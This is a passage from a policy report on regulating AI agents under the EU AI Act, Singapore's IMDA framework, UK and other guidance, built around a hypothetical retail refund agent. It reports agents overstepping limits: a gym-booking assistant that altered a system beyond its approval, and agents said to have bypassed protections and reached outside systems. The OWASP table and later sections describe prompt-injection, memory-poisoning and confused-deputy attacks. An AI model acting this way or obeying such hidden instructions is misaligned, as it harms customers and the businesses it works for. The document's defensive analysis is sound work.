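For the high-risk entries, the vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, prepare technical documentation and enable automatic logging. It must meet requirements on accuracy and security (Article 15) and design the system for human oversight (Article 14). For credit and hiring, the vendor can check the system's conformity without an outside auditor. It must then register the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The retailer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell applicants or customers that it is using the system in decisions about them (Article 26).

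The vendor can't easily avoid these duties by splitting the software into parts. One agent might collect a customer's payment history, another summarise it and a third recommend whether to offer credit. The first two might look procedural on their own, but the Commission would assess all three as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies this principle expressly to agentic systems.

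Annex III excludes credit systems whose purpose is to detect financial fraud, and the draft keeps this exclusion even when their output feeds into a credit assessment. If a fraud-checking agent effectively blocks an instalment plan, the fraud exception and the rule on combined systems lead to different classifications, and the draft doesn't state which rule prevails.

### Agents without a single intended purpose

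The classification depends on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This suits software built for one job, but the user of a general agent that can browse the web, open files and run code may supply the purpose in one sentence, months after buying it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Annex III lists this new use, even though the software itself may not have changed.

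Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that it remains unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category simply by describing a different use, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. They welcome the European Commission's draft guidelines as a clarification. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

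A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the uses it excludes. Under the draft, version C would be high-risk if the vendor advertised it as a worker for any office task and showed it sorting CVs in a demonstration, even if the terms of service prohibited its use for hiring. If the instructions, contract and sales pages all limited version C to refunds, it would not be high-risk. However, the passage on disclaimers concerns how the provider describes the product, and doesn't require the provider to stop the agent from opening a folder of job applications.

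The Commission's reasoning can also be challenged. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. The draft guidelines repeat that distinction, then treat foreseeability as a reason to extend the intended purpose. A provider that sincerely excluded hiring could argue that a customer's foreseeable breach of the terms is misuse, which the Act handles separately. The Court of Justice would have to decide, since the guidelines don't bind it.

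The guidelines are also not final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after delays (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and the consultation closed on 23 July (DLA Piper, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it had not done so by early December. A provider can use the draft to see how the Commission reads the Act, but the details will probably change.

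### Transparency and AI literacy

Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, so the vendor must build a notice into version C. Except for standard editing, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also give the output a machine-detectable mark. This duty could cover the replies that version A drafts.

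The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026).

The vendor and the retailer must also support the AI literacy of the staff who operate the software. The Omnibus weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge. Apart from this duty and the prohibitions, the Act requires almost nothing of a retailer that lets version C handle refunds. It does not require the retailer to cap payments, log the agent's actions or appoint anyone to supervise the agent.

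### The model and the Code of Practice

Version C also contains another company's general-purpose model. All providers of such models must document them and give certain information to companies that build on them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation. These duties fall on the model's provider, and the retailer doesn't take them on by choosing an agent with a powerful model.

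The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply, though they may show compliance in other ways. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe, its safety chapter requires providers to test models with the tools and surrounding software that turn them into agents, and to study how the models behave over sequences of actions as well as in reply to single requests. Every provider must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also consider whether a model might keep adapting after release or collude with other AI systems. Outside evaluators take part in the assessment. If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

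The provider still makes many of the important choices. It defines the capability levels at which it would consider a risk unacceptable, sets a safety margin, and selects safeguards such as access controls, staged release or limits on agents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider must also decide who inside the company holds four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work.

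The Code doesn't address everyday mistakes by agents. Version C could pay €50,000 to the wrong customer even if the model company honoured every commitment, because a refund error is not a systemic risk. The model company also doesn't know that the agent has access to the retailer's bank account, or on what terms the retailer granted it.

### Who is responsible for an agent built from several parts

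The model company, the vendor and the retailer each have their own role under the Act, but those roles can change. Under Article 25, a retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer uses the refund agent to rank job applications, the retailer takes on the provider's duties and the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system.

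The retailer would then need information that only the vendor has. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing, because a consistent exclusion both helps keep their product out of the high-risk category and releases them from helping a customer who ignores it. That customer would still have to prove that the agent complies, but would have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs.

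More suppliers make this harder. Suppose the retailer builds its own credit agent from one company's model, another's software for running agents, a credit agency's data service and a bank's payment tool. If the retailer puts the agent into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with each supplier on the information and technical access the retailer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The Omnibus also made breaches of these supply-chain duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

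The retailer can sign a written agreement only with suppliers it knows in advance. An agent that finds a new tool while working, or passes a task to another company's agent, may rely on a supplier with which the retailer has no agreement. Article 25(4) also covers only high-risk systems, so the bank that supplies version C's payment tool does not have to sign such an agreement with the vendor for refunds.

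Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands. Model providers have the most technical expertise but can't foresee every combination of tools and surroundings, while vendors and deployers know the setting but know less about the model. Disclosure helps only if someone has the relevant information, and some risks appear only once all the parts work together. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The article's duties take effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring systems.

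Which authority supervises a system also depends on who supplies the model and the software. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. National authorities supervise most others. If the vendor of version C uses another company's model, a national authority supervises the vendor and the AI Office supervises the model company. If the model company sold the same refund agent directly, the AI Office would supervise it as provider of both the model and the agent, while a national authority would still supervise the retailer. Providers of agents must also comply with other laws, including the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

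### Does the Act regulate fixed products?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI better than agents because it assumes that a system's boundaries can be defined when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company has a clear role. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly because they work across other companies' software and adapt their behaviour over long tasks.

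One example is a small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. The agent found suitable products and managed stock, but lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is one informal experiment, but it illustrates why a test before sale may reveal little about how an agent will behave with different people and incentives.

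The European Commission, by contrast, holds that the Act's existing definitions already cover agents. The Act's wording supports this, since it defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy and allows for adaptation after deployment. The Act also accounts for changes to high-risk systems. Their providers must keep managing risks and monitoring performance after sale, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But a change isn't considered substantial if the provider planned for it in the original assessment and it doesn't alter the system's intended purpose. A vendor could therefore try to avoid a new assessment by describing future tools broadly in the original one.

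The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, but the Act's duties may still not fit them. The Commission itself has invited bids for outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are high-risk and also use a model with systemic risk, which face the most requirements under the Act. Fewer requirements apply to Version C when it handles refunds. The high-risk duties would not apply even if the vendor never changed it, because refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

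Their criticism applies more directly to the instalment-credit agent. If the vendor puts it on the market in November 2027, it stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The vendor might later replace the model, and the retailer might give the agent access to customers' bank transactions and raise the amount it can lend. Each change could considerably alter the agent's decisions, but the Act doesn't specify whether a new model, a new data source or a higher limit is a significant change in design.

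## Guidance and standards written for agents

Singapore has published guidance on the question the AI Act leaves open. Its framework for agents treats a new model or a change in autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review. For critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions, it suggests an immediate new risk assessment. A lender that followed this advice would probably reassess its credit agent before replacing the model or letting the agent approve larger loans, but no law requires the lender to follow it. Most of what regulators and standards bodies have written for agents since December 2025 is more specific than the older frameworks, and most of it is voluntary.

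### Singapore's framework and its legal force

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework is for organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, so the retailer could use it even though a vendor wrote version C. IMDA, which developed the framework, published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

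Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places the framework among Singapore's non-binding guidelines, along with proposed guidelines on what regulators expect of financial institutions that use AI, including agents. A retailer in Singapore could ignore the agent framework without breaking the law, although a business partner could require compliance by contract.

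Under the framework's four dimensions, an organisation should first assess the agent's risks and limit what it can do. It should then make specific people accountable for the agent, put technical controls in place, and give users what they need to use it responsibly. If monitoring later reveals a problem, the organisation should reassess the risks and tighten the limits.

### Choosing tasks and setting limits

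Some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. To help organisations decide when to use an agent, IMDA separates the factors that make an error more harmful from those that make one more likely. Errors do more harm when the field tolerates few mistakes, the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, it can change records as well as read them, or its actions are hard to undo. They are more likely when the task is complex, the agent plans its own steps, it reads untrusted material, or a vendor runs it in ways the organisation can't inspect. Version C has most of these risk factors, since it pays out money, reads messages from strangers and comes from a vendor.

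In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, turned such factors into rules when it replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent that reads every internal request. The company first scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

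Dayos puts requests for access in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. An organisation can withdraw access later, but it can't undo someone having read a confidential file in the meantime. Refunds have the same problem. The retailer can reverse the entry in its accounts, but it may never recover the money if a fraudster has emptied the bank account. An organisation that uses reversibility to decide how much freedom an agent gets should therefore consider whether it can reverse the effects of an action as well as the record of it.

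Once an organisation has chosen a task, it should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, write a procedure for it to follow, and keep a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software over limits written into the agent's instructions. For example, even if the retailer instructs version C never to pay more than €200, a cleverly worded message from a customer might lead the model to attempt a larger refund. The attempt will fail if the payment service itself rejects refunds above €200. Like the older frameworks, IMDA leaves the organisation to set the limit.

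Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent and recorded in a central register. Without a register, an organisation can lose track of how many agents it runs and what they can access, a problem IMDA calls "agent sprawl". Permissions should normally expire, and one agent should not be able to pass them to another. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent more authority than they have, so an employee who can approve refunds up to €200 could not authorise version C to pay €500. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems do not work well when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

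Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies several of these ideas to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank details, and the system records every step in a tamper-proof log. If the credential set a ceiling for each refund, a similar design would stop version C from paying €50,000 to a customer who was owed €50, but it would not catch an undeserved refund below the ceiling.

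### Accountability and approvals

Under the second dimension, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for its actions. IMDA suggests having senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the rules and report faults.

An organisation that buys an agent should settle security, performance and data protection in the contract. It should also ask the vendor for technical features such as a log of tool calls and separate credentials for each agent. If the vendor can't supply them, the organisation should consider another product or restrict what the agent can reach. The drug company MSD, for example, confines agents in purchased software to the vendor's own platform by default. This advice fills a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't require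 a written agreement with suppliers for version C's refund work.

The framework recommends approval gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own gates, for instance for purchases above a certain amount. This advice is hard to apply when an agent's ordinary work consists of such actions. IMDA lists "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action, and version C makes a payment every time it grants a refund. If a person had to approve each one, the retailer's employee would again have less than a minute per case.

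Elsewhere, however, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. This suggests that the retailer should approve large or unusual refunds and control the others by different means. The framework gives no method for choosing the threshold. It advises organisations to audit the people who give approvals, since they may come to trust an agent that has usually been right.

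### Testing, release and information for users

The third dimension covers technical controls from design to daily use. Before release, an organisation should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs. It should test whole sequences of actions, and it should repeat the tests because an agent may act differently when given the same request twice.

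Agents that pass these tests separately may still fail when they work together. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent works as designed, but one could promise a customer a refund that the other refuses. The organisation would find the conflict only by testing both agents on the same case.

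IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually because tests can't cover everything. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with two AI coding assistants in October 2025. It first gave them only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and a route to approved connections, and had testers attack these controls. It then began extending the assistants to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

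An organisation should keep monitoring its agents after release, and decide in advance which alerts can wait for a scheduled review and which should stop the agent. If nobody can be reached to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

The fourth dimension concerns two kinds of users. Employees who work with agents need training in how agents fail, and enough practice that they can still do the work themselves if an agent breaks down. People who use an organisation's agent, such as the retailer's customers, should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide and how it uses their data. They should also have a human to contact if the agent malfunctions or they are "dissatisfied with a decision".

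That contact is the closest the framework comes to redress. IMDA doesn't specify whether the contact must be able to reverse a refusal, how quickly they must respond, or whether the organisation should compensate a customer for a mistake. A retailer could publish an email address, reply to every complaint with the agent's original explanation, and still follow this part of the advice.

### What version 1.5 changed

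More than 60 companies gave IMDA feedback on the first version. The revision kept the four dimensions but added the material on change reviews, risks from several agents working together, and the choice between software-enforced limits and written instructions. It also added system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers as risk factors. It recommends that organisations check their human approvers by tracking how often the approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

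Another addition applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw launched with few security controls. IMDA advises against running it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against installing it on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It also advises organisations to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and to attempt forbidden actions to check that the controls block them.

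The revision also adds many case studies, but they provide limited evidence. Companies contributed them to describe their own practices, and the framework doesn't report how often the controls failed. For example, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for the requests its agent handles without an engineer.

Several of the systems are also closer to version B than to version C. The Singaporean bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, but staff make every decision. X0PA's recruitment agents rank applicants, and people approve the shortlist and the final choice. Workday tells users that its human resources agents can't make hiring or promotion decisions. Keeping people in charge may be wise, but these cases offer little evidence about how to govern agents whose decisions nobody confirms.

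Terminal 3's payroll agent is more informative, and so are the 26 agents that Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs around the clock across almost all its functions. Stability was more cautious with its first agent for the public, and has employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. This protects well against malicious instructions but would be slow and costly for a retailer with 10,000 requests a month. Stability expects to stop this vetting as the agent becomes more reliable.

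### How British regulators apply existing law to agents

UK regulators have concentrated on how existing law applies to agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the data protection regulator (ICO); and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The DRCF's *Call for Views*, a 2025 consultation on agents, states that the forum is not a separate legal entity, so any duty its publications describe must come from a law that one of the four enforces.

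The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper published in March 2026, sets out the regulators' early thinking. It aims to inform debate and contains no new rules. In *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin highlights one of the paper's examples, a retail assistant that could concern all four regulators at once. The assistant would come under the ICO because it uses customers' data, and under the CMA if it misled customers about their right to a refund. The FCA could become involved if it also arranged credit, and Ofcom if the retailer ran it as part of a service with online safety duties.

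The CMA's practical guidance for businesses that deploy agents, published on 9 March 2026, compares agents with employees. According to *When AI Acts*, an article from SCL, a British technology law society, the CMA's accompanying research identifies three dangers: agents might steer consumers towards choices that benefit the business, consumers might rely on agents so much that they stop checking the results, and competing companies' agents might coordinate prices. Price coordination could happen without any individual customer noticing a bad decision, so rules that let people contest decisions about themselves would do little to prevent it.

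On 8 October 2026, the ICO also announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

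At the same time, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code. In British data protection law, breaching such a code doesn't by itself make a company liable, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account where relevant. A final code would therefore have more legal weight than Singapore's framework. The ICO also acknowledged that the way companies train general-purpose models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government. As Neely observes, existing law applies to agents, but nobody has yet established that it works well enough.

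On 30 October, the four regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for an individual consumer, and how the regulators will work together. In the refund case, a customer might use a personal agent to request a refund from version C. Two companies' agents would then negotiate without the customer or an employee following the exchange. If the customer's agent accepted store credit instead of cash, the retailer would need to know whether the customer had authorised that choice.

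The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November. Through the DRCF (2026), they reported on their joint work and set out what they expect of companies that bring personal agents to market. They want companies to approach them early, and complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore, a former deputy director of the UK's Government Digital Service, argues that the government should also publish a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefits claim can have more serious consequences than a mistaken purchase, and a citizen can't take the claim to a competing provider.

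### When an agent needs financial authorisation

The FCA's guidance has the clearest legal consequences of the British publications. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agents may need authorisation when they launch and others may need it later as they develop. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that technology companies could therefore come under financial regulation.

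These duties depend on what an agent does, but few AI rules take that into account. If a technology company offers an agent that explains loans, then gives it a tool to apply for one on the user's behalf, the company may now be arranging credit and need authorisation, even if the model is the same. Carrying out a regulated financial activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption can be a crime.

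Authorised firms and their senior managers can't pass their obligations to an AI agent, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA can already take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they manage, and the Consumer Duty already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both rules apply to a bank that uses an agent, although neither was written for agents.

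The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of how firms handle AI, drawing on the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. IMDA reached the same conclusion from the point of view of the organisation that runs the agent. The difference is that a British bank that sets no limits and harms its customers may breach rules the FCA can enforce.

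### Security lists and technical standards

Security specialists have focused on how an agent can be attacked or misused. In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Developers can use the list to plan defences and tests, and IMDA recommends it as further reading. The table gives a hypothetical example of each risk in version C.

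| OWASP risk | How it might arise in refund work |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A customer's message contains hidden instructions to approve the refund. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent calls the payment tool repeatedly and pays the same refund several times. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses a manager's credentials to exceed its own limit. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool for looking up orders contains malicious code. |
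| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to write and run harmful code. |
| Memory and context poisoning | A fraudster gets the agent to store a false note that affects later requests. |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker impersonates the retailer's fraud-checking agent. |
| Cascading failures | One wrong order record causes errors in refunds, stock and accounts. |
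| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads an employee to approve a fraudulent refund. |
| Rogue agents | A compromised agent keeps issuing payments outside its assigned task. |

The list is more useful than a general warning about security because an engineer can turn each entry into a test. To test the first entry, the retailer could send version C a hundred messages with hidden instructions and count the unauthorised payments it attempts. But the list is voluntary, and security is only part of governing an agent. Version C could resist every attack and still refuse honest customers because the retailer gave it an outdated returns policy.

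NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents on 17 February 2026, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative, which has three pillars. The first supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols that let agents communicate with other systems. The third funds and conducts research on security and identity, including how a system can verify which agent it is dealing with.

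At launch, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) mainly collected information. NIST asked for evidence on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It planned meetings from April on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI, and promised research and guidelines in the months that followed. It describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, and they are meant to inform standards that industry would write.

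If this work succeeds, it could produce a shared standard for verifying an agent's identity. The retailer can give version C an identity that its own systems recognise, but a customer's bank or personal agent also needs a way to verify it. A shared standard could let them confirm that version C belongs to the retailer and has permission to pay refunds, though not that a particular customer deserved one.

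### A proposed EU consumer law

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would bind companies that sell to consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital businesses.

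Article 10 matters most for the refund case. It would prohibit businesses from designing or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, so it would rarely cover a version C that tells elderly customers they have no right to return anything. Article 10, as the blog describes it, does not require significant harm. If the agent operated through a chat window on the retailer's website, it could breach the article because it would be likely to deceive customers. Existing EU consumer law already forbids misleading people about their rights, and the proposal would keep the substance of those rules.

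Article 10 could also matter when a consumer uses a shopping agent. A seller might hide instructions on a product page telling visiting agents to choose the most expensive model. The consumer would pay more without ever seeing the instructions. A court could reasonably find that the page had distorted the consumer's economic behaviour through the agent. But the seller might argue that the page influenced only software, so explicit wording on agents would be safer than relying on a court's interpretation of the general rule.

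The proposal would also let the Commission add deceptive designs to a blacklist without a new law, so it could respond if sellers developed new ways to mislead agents. For some breaches that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. By mid-November, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position, so these duties may change considerably.

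### China, France and Spain

China's May 2026 guidelines, reported by Xinhua, aim to regulate agents and encourage companies to develop them. Unlike the European Commission, Chinese authorities treat agents as a separate category. This makes it easier to write rules about their actions, but the guidelines are not legislation.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published a note on agents and connected the work to its discussions with other G7 regulators, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Spain's data protection authority has also commented on agents. A company that runs the same agent in several countries therefore has more and more guidance to compare, even where the same EU law applies.

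### Where the guidance agrees

IMDA, OWASP and the FCA favour limiting what an agent can do. IMDA and the British regulators agree that a company remains responsible when its agent acts autonomously. There is much less guidance on redress. IMDA recommends a human contact, while the proposed Digital Fairness Act would rely on the remedies in consumer law. None of the publications now in force adds a legal duty for the retailer to cap version C's refunds, keep an action log or have a person review a refusal.

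| Issuer and instrument | Date | Legal force | Main audience | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 | December 2025 | Voluntary | Developers and security teams | Authority and security testing |
| IMDA, agent framework | January 2026; revised May | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Authority, oversight, testing and records; a human contact for complaints |
| NIST, standards initiative | February 2026 | Voluntary; launched with requests for input | Industry and researchers | Research on authority and security testing |
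| ICO, call for evidence | October 2026 | No new duties; statutory code planned | Developers, deployers and others with evidence | To be settled in the guidance and code |
| DRCF, joint statement | October 2026 | No new duties; explains existing law | Companies that offer personal agents | Duties under each regulator's existing law |
| European Commission, Digital Fairness Act | November 2026 | Proposal; binding if adopted | Businesses that sell to consumers | Redress through consumer law |
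| FCA, approach to agents | November 2026 | Guidance on binding financial rules | Financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms | Authority and responsibility |

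## Setting what an agent may decide and do

Under guidance for agents, the retailer should limit version C, but it still has to choose the limits and find a way to enforce them. Together, the limits define the agent's delegated authority, the set of actions it may take on behalf of a person or organisation. An agent's tools often let it do more than anyone meant to authorise. In August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved this method, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency.

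### Listing actions and granting access

The retailer can start by listing every action version C's tools make possible, including those it never expects the agent to take. For each action, it asks how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo the effects. The table shows one possible result.

| Action | Effect of an error | Can the retailer undo it? | Authority granted |
|---|---|---|---|
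| Read an order | Personal data may reach the wrong person | Not after disclosure | Only the order in the request |
| Pay a refund of up to €100 | The retailer loses up to €100 | Only if it can recover the money | Allowed, within a daily limit |
| Pay a larger refund | The loss could be serious | Only if it can recover the money | An employee must approve |
| Refuse a refund | A customer goes without money owed | Yes, but the delay may cause harm | Allowed, with a person to contact |
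| Change a customer's bank details | Later refunds go to a fraudster | The record, but perhaps not the payments | None |
| Close an account | A customer loses access to services | Partly | Recommendation only |

In guidance published in May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. They also warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, as Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports. A €100 cap arguably makes each refund low-risk, but it doesn't make thousands of refunds together low-risk.

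The next step is to give the agent only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation can restrict which tools an agent has, when it may use them, what inputs it may give them, how much data they return, and what it may pass to other agents. Version C might get the payment tool only after it finds a matching order. The tool could then reject any refund that exceeds the purchase price or goes to a bank account other than the one that paid. Restricting the account may protect the retailer from fraud more than capping the amount does, because a thief gains little from a refund that goes to the original buyer.

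How much access an agent needs depends on how it does the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares a plan that processes approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the first would do the job equally well with less access. The retailer should therefore ask whether version C needs an outside fraud-scoring service before deciding what data the service may receive.

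Many agent products already offer fixed permissions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code has a list of blocked commands, and Codex, another coding agent, starts with network access off. For payments, the retailer also needs limits on rate and duration. A cap of €100 per refund and a maximum of 20 refunds an hour would limit losses to €2,000 an hour, even if the agent misread the returns policy every time. If the permission also expired each evening, someone would have to renew it, which would give them a reason to look at the day's payments.

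### Whose authority the agent uses

Giving version C a finance manager's login is the quickest way to connect it to the payment system, but the agent would then have all the manager's powers, and every refund would be recorded under the manager's name. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), summarizing the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), calls this impersonation. The proposed remedy is a separate credential showing that the agent acts on someone's behalf.

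Credentials differ in what they establish. An API key is a secret string that lets anyone with it use an account, so the payment service can't distinguish version C from a thief who copied the key. An OAuth token, commonly used to give one application limited access to another, can restrict the agent to certain functions, but permission to send email normally doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. A workload identity establishes which program is making a request, but not on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type is enough and that organisations need to combine them.

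*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* proposes a credential that contains the agent's identity, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and digital signatures that other parties can check. For version C, the credential could name the finance manager who granted the authority and state the €100 cap. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes such temporary permission from ownership, which links an agent to the human responsible for it. The retailer should record both, so that someone remains responsible for the agent after a permission expires.

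The customer who asks for a refund doesn't give version C authority over the retailer's money. If the customer writes that a manager has approved €900, the agent can check this claim, but the message is not itself an approval. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its authority from an instruction that would expand that authority.

### Passing authority to another agent

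This distinction is easily lost when agents pass work to each other. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for a purpose its owner never approved.

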